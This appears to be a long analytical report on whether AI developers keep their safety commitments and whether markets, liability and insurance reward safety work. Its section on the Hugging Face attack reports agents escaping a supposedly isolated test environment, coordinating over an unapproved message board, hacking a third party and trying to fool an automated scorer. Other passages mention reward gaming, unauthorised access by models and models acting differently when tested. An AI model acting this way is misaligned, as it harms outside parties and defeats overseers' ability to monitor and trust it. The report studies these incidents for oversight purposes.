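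A risk ceiling is difficult to apply to AI because the risk is hard to estimate. Tests alone can rule out only fairly common failures. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes n independent tests without failing, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million. These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

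Aircraft engineers have the same problem, since nobody can fly a new airliner for three billion hours before selling it. They calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and computers, and how many of these would have to fail together. AI researchers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model. A numerical ceiling is therefore more practical for dangerous behavior that testers can trigger deliberately, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, than for behavior that would appear only in circumstances nobody has thought to test, such as a model acting against its operators.

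## Whether developers keep their safety commitments

A developer's budget is weak evidence of how careful it is. Its conduct is better evidence, especially when a promise becomes hard to keep. Since 2023 the leading developers have promised to reserve compute for alignment research, to publish safety frameworks, and to stop work on models they could not make safe. Outsiders can compare several of these promises with what the companies later did.

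### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. The indicators range from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Each reviewer graded the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

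Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. In the table, "existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
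| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

These grades come from the tables in the full report. In its summary, the institute says only that no company scored above a C- in existential safety. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is listed as a C in the tables but as a C+ in one sentence, so a difference of half a grade probably means little.

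The reviewers' comments are more informative than the letter grades. They found "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risks even at the three top-scoring developers, which did better than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. They also noted that external testers finished testing an OpenAI model only "after some period of broad internal use". A month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI had a serious accident with models it was using internally.

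### How far to trust the index

The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and it chose the reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the institute's worries about advanced AI.

Some of the indicators reflect the institute's opinions too. One records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a developer that considers a ban mistaken can lose marks however careful it is. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Mistral told Axios that the method also penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers add the safety controls.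 Since the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, readers can't tell whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade.

A panel of worried experts would probably grade every company harshly, which would affect the grades more than the companies' ranking. But the ranking itself is based on incomplete information, because only five of the nine companies answered the survey and the reviewers had little to assess at several of the others. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

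Several findings rest on public documents rather than the panel's opinions. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, and four had published no safety framework. OpenAI's rules let its leaders overrule its internal safety advisers.

That last finding means some companies broke a promise. The companies at the Seoul summit agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed and twelve had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had both signed, but the institute still found no framework from either in June 2026.

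The Future of Life Institute quotes Russell as saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This claim goes further than the revised frameworks, which give companies more room to do that but don't show that they plan to.

### OpenAI's promise of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the 20% and had repeatedly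 refused its requests for chips.

If those accounts are right, OpenAI did not keep the promise while the team existed. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept it since, partly because of how the promise was worded. The 20% referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which is a fixed amount, so the company could keep the promise in full and still give alignment a tiny share of its compute. If its total compute tripled every year, the promised amount would fall from a fifth of the total in 2023 to less than 1% by 2026. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule, named no auditor and did not define alignment work, so the four years could end in July 2027 without anyone outside knowing whether it had kept the promise.

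### Pledges to stop

Promises to stop work could cost developers far more than promises of compute. In December 2025 METR found that, of the twelve developers with published policies, eight had set conditions for halting a model's development and nine for halting its release. Meta's wording was the bluntest. It said that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". OpenAI required enough safeguards before releasing a model with "high" capabilities, and during development as well if the capabilities were "critical".

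By July 2026, the index's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges. Seven months earlier, METR had counted all four among the eight. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in the meantime. OpenAI's pledge had included an exception since 2025, so METR and the reviewers may have judged it differently.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy, it would stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that rule with a more flexible one. Semafor reports that a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The index's reviewers say Anthropic will now consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. According to Firstpost, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, justified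 the change by saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI had added its exception in April 2025, allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It reasoned that a precaution achieves less once another system already poses a similar danger.

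Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it might pause development or release if a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready. In its February 2025 framework, it said that such precautions protect society only if all relevant developers take them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Meta also retreated, according to the index's findings, which include no explanation from the company.

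None of these exceptions appears in the four companies' Seoul promise to halt any model whose risks they could not keep within limits.

### When a rival's carelessness is a good excuse

Anthropic has gradually made its safety commitments more dependent on what its rivals do. Its first policy, in September 2023, let it loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was heading for catastrophe. By October 2024 Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if any frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, though it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Since February 2026 Anthropic's decision on whether to pause has also depended partly on competitors.

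The argument behind these clauses works reasonably well for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If a capable model with weak safeguards is already available, another developer's strict safeguards inconvenience its customers and stop few attacks.

But the argument fails when a model misbehaves by itself. In that case, a rival's poor security is no reason for a developer to run its own experiments less carefully. Suppose two developers each have a 2% chance per year of their agents escaping control and doing serious damage. The chance that at least one has such an accident is about 4%. If one developer halves its risk, that chance falls to about 3%, even if the other changes nothing.

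A clause about rivals could therefore apply only to safeguards against misuse, and not to the rules on containing and monitoring a developer's own models. The index's reviewers complained that the clauses go further, and that none of the developers has to apply its framework strictly "when competitors do not apply similar practices". If every company reserves that right, the least careful one can set the standard for all. Each company also judges its rivals' safeguards itself, usually with incomplete information and a commercial interest in the answer.

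### Retreats and corrections

Safety rules written in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026, so a company that revises its framework is not necessarily retreating from its commitments. One useful test is whether the company's reason concerns the danger or the competition. Moving a threshold is a correction if researchers have discovered that it measures the wrong ability, but it is a retreat if the danger is the same and caution has only become a greater competitive disadvantage.

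By this test, Anthropic's change to its promise to stop was mostly a retreat, because Kaplan's reason was about competitors. Other parts of the revision look more like corrections. Anthropic now publishes dated safety goals and records whether it met them. It reports, for example, that by 2 April 2026 it had started two ambitious research projects as planned and finished an internal report on how its data retention affects its safeguards. It also shares an unredacted version of its roadmap with all full-time staff, who could notice if the public version misled people. Goals like these are easier to check than a promise to stop under conditions that may never arise, but keeping them also requires the company to give up much less.

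A revision is also more suspicious if it comes just before the rule would have applied than if it comes years ahead. Anthropic dropped its pledge the same month it was training Claude Mythos Preview, which turned out to be too dangerous for general release. So the company gave itself more discretion at about the time it first needed it. The old rule might not have stopped the training, though, since Anthropic could have judged its safeguards adequate.

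ARI's accusation that all three leading developers "walked back or worked around" their commitments therefore fairly describes what happened to the pause pledges, but the new frameworks are not worse in every respect. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and they judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed among the nine companies.

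Amodei still makes one promise to stop. He believes that AI can be built safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise doesn't specify any test result or event that would change his mind, so an outsider could never show that he had broken it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Written promises matter less if a company cannot carry out its precautions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and placed them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

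METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated over several days through an unapproved message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were stuck on extremely hard problems, some perhaps impossible. Within hours they found a way to cheat, and they then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

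OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's scorer never made the check the agents feared, so the attack gained them nothing. It also describes a few agents that refused to take part because they thought the hacking was unethical.

The main dates show how long OpenAI took to understand what was happening:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent use an unapproved message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have.
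- 5 July: security staff opened an incident after an outage. They fixed what they knew about and tests resumed, but those in charge did not realise that agents were working together.
- 11 to 13 July: the attack on Hugging Face reached its height.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- 19 July: an OpenAI security alert led to an investigation.
- 20 and 21 July: OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and then said so publicly.

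Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's record before the attack is poor. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on much of its other work but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This slightly overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. More tellingly, a separate comparison suggests that the instructions and controls that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold.

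OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove some protections, since testing a heavily restricted model would not show what a less restricted one could do. But removing them made containment and monitoring more important. The company had the tools to notice the problem and had seen early signs of it. It now says some of those signs should have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI behaved better once it knew what had happened. It admitted responsibility within about a day, published a long report, and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood, read around 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. Neither group took payment. They state that, apart from redactions they mark in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

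But the investigation was narrow. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, almost entirely from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes. So although their findings are the best independent evidence, the account of what OpenAI did wrong comes mainly from OpenAI. METR has since asked developers to log such incidents and open the worst ones to deeper investigation, The Decoder reports.

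### Lapses at Anthropic

Anthropic checked its own records only after OpenAI disclosed an accident, prompted by that disclosure, and on 30 July it reported three incidents of its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a contractor's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake, and that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had been monitoring many of its other uses of agents, but it usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring.

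In the same document, Anthropic admits that it accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this, because a model trained that way may learn to hide what it is thinking. Its human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings about training tasks that rewarded cheating. *The Next Web*'s "Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off" describes a further lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in one of its own risk reports.

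These lapses could all have happened without bad faith, because a company that intends to keep a rule can still break it through a wrong setting or an overworked reviewer. Outsiders know about most of them because the companies chose to publish them. This makes it hard to compare Anthropic and OpenAI with developers that publish less, which may have had fewer lapses or may not have looked for them.

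### Giving up speed or sales

Despite this record, developers have made real sacrifices on several occasions. OpenAI's pause of some training in August 2026 comes closest to a kept promise, because its policy required safeguards during the development of a model as dangerous as Astra might be. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems, and that it moved safety work first.

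OpenAI says the changes caused "great cost and delays". Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pause was partial, and smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a finished product. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months for safety and turned away firms under Chinese control. Keeping the model from the public also protected Anthropic from blame for attacks that criminals might have carried out with it. Still, a company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would probably have released it sooner.

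Two months earlier, Anthropic had weakened its written policy by abandoning its pledge to stop training. It then showed more restraint than most of its rivals ever had, the opposite of what anyone judging it by that policy alone would have predicted.

It had also slowed some of its work before the summer's accidents. In February it discarded three days of Mythos training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features.

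In the most recent case, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, from November 2026 to January, although no accident had prompted it to. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company could wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

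Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion on the stock market, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought that caution was good for the business, or that a six-week delay hardly mattered. The second explanation would fit the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay gains only two or three days.

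Outsiders have also struggled to establish what Anthropic stopped. Amodei wrote that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage as planned. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. That is a reasonable guess about the staff, but it is much weaker evidence than an inspection would provide.

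### Whether restraint would last without a duty

These cases show that developers sometimes put safety ahead of money. They are less reassuring about the future, because in each case the company decided when to start, what to stop and when to resume. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted in September that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

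The events of that August show why verification matters. On 19 August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks after the July incidents. The two statements may be compatible, since a company can pause some tasks without slowing down overall. But nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the pause until the company mentioned it.

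No developer has yet faced the hardest test, which is to keep waiting while a careless rival overtakes it. Kaplan's explanation in February suggests that Anthropic would not wait for long. Its conduct since then is consistent with this, as it has given up weeks or months of its lead but stayed in front. The leading developers' support for a wider pause is conditional too. The institute points out that their proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

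Some of the restraint in 2026 was not voluntary. In June the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Delays that a government orders or requests are not evidence of what companies would do on their own.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made some safety commitments legally binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This discourages a company from quietly ignoring its own policy. But the company still writes the policy, so it can lawfully replace a strict commitment with a weak one if it publishes the change and its reasons.

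Anthropic's delay will soon provide a small test of whether outsiders can confirm in real time that a developer is keeping a promise. In January, its embedded evaluators should be able to see whether the company really delayed pretraining, and whether security and alignment had improved enough to justify starting it.

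## Whether competition and liability reward enough safety work

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to move somewhat more slowly in 2026, although no law required it. Whether developers keep doing so depends partly on how it affects their profits.

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $200 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion harm by half a percentage point. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, for a net benefit to society of $300 million. But the developer counts only the share of the harm it would bear itself. If that share is 10%, the measure saves it an expected $50 million, so it doesn't invest. It would invest if its share were half, because the measure would then save it $250 million.

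Now suppose the measure also delays the developer's next model, and $300 million of profit goes to a rival that releases first. The developer that would bear half of the harm would give up $500 million to save $250 million, so it declines too. A developer that would bear all of the harm would only break even. Society loses little from the transfer because the rival still earns the $300 million, although some customers may have to wait or settle for a worse model.

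Harm to outsiders and fear of losing profit to rivals are separate problems with different remedies. If all developers took the measure together, no profit would shift between them. The developer that would bear half of the harm would then agree to it, but the one that would bear 10% would still have no reason to, because the measure pays for itself only if a developer would bear more than 40% of the harm.

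### Racing

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a certain ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of one. A disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else.

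The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins. At 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. If there are two teams and each knows the other's ability, the result is simple:

winner's safety = lead in ability ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be as careful as it likes.

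In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's ability. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 70% with two teams and 88% with five. If there are two teams and everyone's ability is public, the chance averages 80%, because teams that know they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. This result counts slightly against asking developers to publish what their AI systems can do. The model doesn't cover publishing safety precautions, which might instead reassure a rival that it need not cut its own.

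In practice, AI developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, and a company that loses one release can win the next, so losing should be less frightening than in a single race with one winner. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the heads of the leading companies describe advanced AI as a turning point for humanity. If they believe that whoever builds it first will decide what follows, they will race as hard as bitter rivals would, even if they are wrong.

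A race can also leave everyone worse off without changing who leads it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a company that cuts its safety spending gains an advantage until its competitors make the same cuts. All of them then spend less on safety than they would like, and hold roughly the same positions as before. In this case, a safety rule that applied to all of them would do them little harm.

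The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed harm to outsiders and the structure of the market among the reasons developers may invest too little in safety. Developing a model is expensive, serving one more customer costs little, and products with many users tend to attract more. In highly competitive markets with these features, firms tend to invest too little in safety. But the report also described an incentive to invest in it, since a reputation for risky products could cost a developer more in the long run than a delay would.

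Empirical evidence on underinvestment in safety seems to be scarce, and much of what exists is anecdotal. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites a report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to hurry through tests to meet a launch date. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent expected competition to push firms to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable. Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study that Trout reviews found that firms in less competitive industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

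Under the theory, competition doesn't always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can all change the outcome. Amodei's "race to the top", in which developers copy each other's good practices to attract staff, would also favor safety.

### Harms that customers notice

A developer loses business over a harm only if its customers notice the harm and care about it. Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent they are. These are some of the AI examples:

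| | Customers suffer | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A person follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work |
| Rare and very large | A coding agent puts a bug into a core system and causes widespread shutdowns | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

Markets work best on small, frequent harms to customers. People soon notice when a chatbot invents facts, public rankings compare how often each model does it, and banks hesitate to use unreliable models for important work. A developer that solved the problem would win a lot of business. Insurers have begun to sell cover against AI errors, and some developers promise to pay customers' legal costs in copyright disputes. Trout sees little need for the government to intervene to reduce such harms.

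Customers still miss some harms to themselves. If a chatbot slowly reinforces a user's delusions, the user may think the product is excellent, and a business may be unable to judge how a complex model will behave across thousands of tasks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the Ford Pinto as a warning. Imported cars were taking a growing share of American sales in the 1960s, and Ford responded by rushing out the Pinto. Its fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, a fault that buyers couldn't see in a showroom.

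Customers put the least pressure on developers to prevent rare, large harms to outsiders. Trout's example of a model escaping during testing came close to happening within a year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was far smaller than in the example, and the attack did not make ChatGPT worse for paying users. A company that spends money to prevent such an attack therefore can't easily show its customers a benefit.

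### Providers and their clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models how demand for reliable products affects safety spending along a supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several client firms, which compete for the same consumers. In the paper's example, the clients are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic model, such a mistake harms the agency, through a fine or a damaged reputation, but not the provider.

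The decisions come in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It negotiates a fee with each client.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The clients decide how much to sell.

A client's cost per sale falls as the model gets safer:

cost = a + b ÷ (safety training)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for errors, and β measures how quickly training removes them.

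A client with lower costs can sell more, partly by taking sales from rivals. Those sales benefit the client but not the industry as a whole, so competing clients invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. If β is 1 and five clients sell moderately similar services, the paper's formulas imply that they invest about 53% more.

That may still be too little. If consumers' gains count as well as profits, the same five clients invest about 3% less than the best amount, but about 9% more when their services are much more alike. This measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. When that harm is included, as in an appendix, the best level of investment may rise or fall, depending on how much of the harm training can prevent. It can fall because safer models make clients' products cheaper, so clients sell more of them, and every sale carries some risk that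 training can't remove.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily help either. Under the same assumptions, going from two clients to five lowers each client's level of safety by about 17%, unless the provider has already trained the model to a higher level. Each client sells less, so it saves less by preventing errors.

The provider may also invest too little. It earns money from safety only through higher fees, and it has to share each client's gain with that client. If it keeps half of the gain, charges by subscription, and its safety training carries over only moderately well to clients' work, it does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The clients would all gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

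Real clients can choose among several providers, a case the paper only sketches. The threat of switching lowers fees but does not change how much a safer model is worth to a client, so investment in safety stays the same. This holds only if switching is costly, because otherwise providers would undercut one another until none made a profit. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also let clients bargain down fees. But a client that moves to an open model loses the provider's extra safety training, and total investment in safety is generally lower.

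No version of the model includes a race between providers, so a provider gains nothing by releasing first. The paper also excludes catastrophic risks. Its results are a good reason to expect competing travel agencies to offer decent chatbots, but hardly any reason to expect a developer to delay a dangerous model while a rival is catching up.

### Firms too poor to pay

Liability can give a developer a reason to avoid harming people who are not its customers, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but the company can lose no more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout reports strong evidence that firms take less care with environmental risks when they could not pay for the damage, and that compulsory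 insurance can help.

Trout tested whether frontier developers have this problem by asking which of them a $20 billion liability would bankrupt, since that is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could easily pay. Many smaller start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases in 2025. Their main assets were ideas and employees, who can leave, but they might have been able to raise the money from investors.

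Trout had previously argued that the industry's main problem was inability to pay for accidents, and was surprised to find that it probably wasn't. The paper supports the new view with a thought experiment in which OpenAI and xAI have to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout doesn't think their chief executives would behave much differently.

The finding looks stronger now for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion on the stock market in November 2026. But $20 billion is a limit on what insurers will cover, and a model could do much more damage than that. In Amodei's scenario of agents hijacking computers across the internet, the damage is hundreds of billions of dollars. A $100 billion judgment would probably not ruin Alphabet, but it might well bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic.

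### Other reasons to take too little care

Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than a shortage of money does. The distortion is worse at a company that is quickly spending its investors' money, because its managers worry about falling behind, which is much more likely to make the company fail than losing an enormous lawsuit. Researchers have found that firms with thin profit margins in other industries tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries.

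Safety research also benefits companies that did not pay for it. Suppose a new way of monitoring agents would cost $30 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million. Together they would save $100 million, but no developer would pay for it alone if the others could copy the results. Governments usually address this problem with public grants.

Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. If an AI company caused a similar accident, much of the damage would fall on its competitors. One expert in the survey thought developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" for fear of the backlash. That fear gives each company an incentive to prevent accidents, but a weaker one than if it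 bore the whole industry's losses itself.

Developers may also expect the government to rescue them after a disaster if it considers AI essential to the economy or national security. This expectation partly conflicts with the fear of a backlash, since a government is unlikely to both rescue an industry and crack down on it.

Finally, some developers may underestimate the danger. Founders of technology companies tend to be optimistic, and the developer most willing to build the most powerful system quickly is probably the one who thinks the risk is lowest. A company would soon correct this mistake if accidents were frequent, but it has no chance to learn from experience when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

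Trout cites a survey as evidence that the overall effect is too little care. In it, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety research to get more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the survey's examples included work on biased decisions, and Trout infers from this that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The survey measures what researchers believe, but many of them have no inside knowledge of what the leading companies do.

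### What insurance could add

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before any harm occurs. If the company with $5 billion in assets had to insure the other $15 billion of a possible $20 billion harm, a 1% annual risk would cost it about $150 million a year in premiums. Halving the risk would save it $75 million a year, but only if the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen. If the insurer can't tell, insurance may make the company more careless, because someone else will pay for the harm. Insurers try to prevent this by leaving part of the loss with the company, inspecting its work or refusing to insure it.

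Developers are unlikely to have much insurance against catastrophes today. Ordinary policies exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one claim. Trout therefore proposes requiring developers to insure against a few kinds of catastrophic accident, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A participant in the expert survey made a similar suggestion, adding that developers could use the mutual to police each other, share safety research and set minimum standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the paper.

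The American nuclear industry is the closest precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant operators created an institute to inspect their plants and share good practice. An operator must belong to the institute to buy coverage from the industry's mutual insurer, which also uses the inspections to help set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

But insurance alone did not achieve it, since another insurer already covered the operators before the 1979 accident. The institute is also backed by a government regulator that can revoke an operator's licence. AI insurers would face a further difficulty because they would have to price catastrophes that have never happened.

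### Harms too large to pay for, or too hard to trace

Some harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for. All American property and casualty insurers together had spare capital of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, so a trillion-dollar catastrophe would use up nearly all of it. After the worst disasters there might be no working courts, or nobody left to sue. Liability gives a developer no reason to prevent damage it will never have to pay for.

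The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay earlier, through extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an accident did $100 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, a court could add $1 billion, the expected cost of the larger harm. In theory this gives the developer the right incentive, but a jury would have to estimate a probability that experts disagree about by orders of magnitude. Trout has suggested a government insurance scheme instead, with premiums based on risk. Nobody could collect after an extinction, so the premiums would in effect be a tax on risk, and someone would still have to estimate that risk.

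Other harms are small enough for a developer to pay for but hard to trace. An intruder might use one company's model to find a flaw, another's to write the attack and an open model to disguise it. The victim may never learn which models were used. If a court would make a developer pay for half of a harm, but victims can prove its involvement only one time in five, the developer again expects to bear 10%. It would then decline the $200 million measure, even if it had no competitors.

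*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that moving an existing liability from clients to their AI provider leaves safety investment unchanged, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding a new liability increases investment if safety work can prevent most of the harm. If most of the harm is unavoidable, the new liability mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall. The finding about moving liability concerns harms that clients would otherwise pay for. Making the developer liable is more likely to affect safety investment when nobody would otherwise pay, as with most harm to strangers.

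### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability would reach too far if people could sue developers when customers misuse their models. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody sues an electricity supplier because a criminal used its power. Ball expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. Since people use intelligence for almost everything, a jury could see almost any misuse of it as foreseeable.

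He also doubts that courts would do the job well. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money, so if a small company built a careless product on Anthropic's model, they might sue Anthropic. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first standards, in whatever order the cases arrived. Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the compensation awarded, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

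Ball nevertheless thinks developers should bear a meaningful part of the harm from their models. If one model enabled 10,000 frauds in a day, he considers it unjust to leave the whole problem to the police and the taxpayer. He therefore proposes a bargain:

- A government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards for developers.
- A developer may choose one of these bodies, which audits it every year and certifies that it meets the standards.
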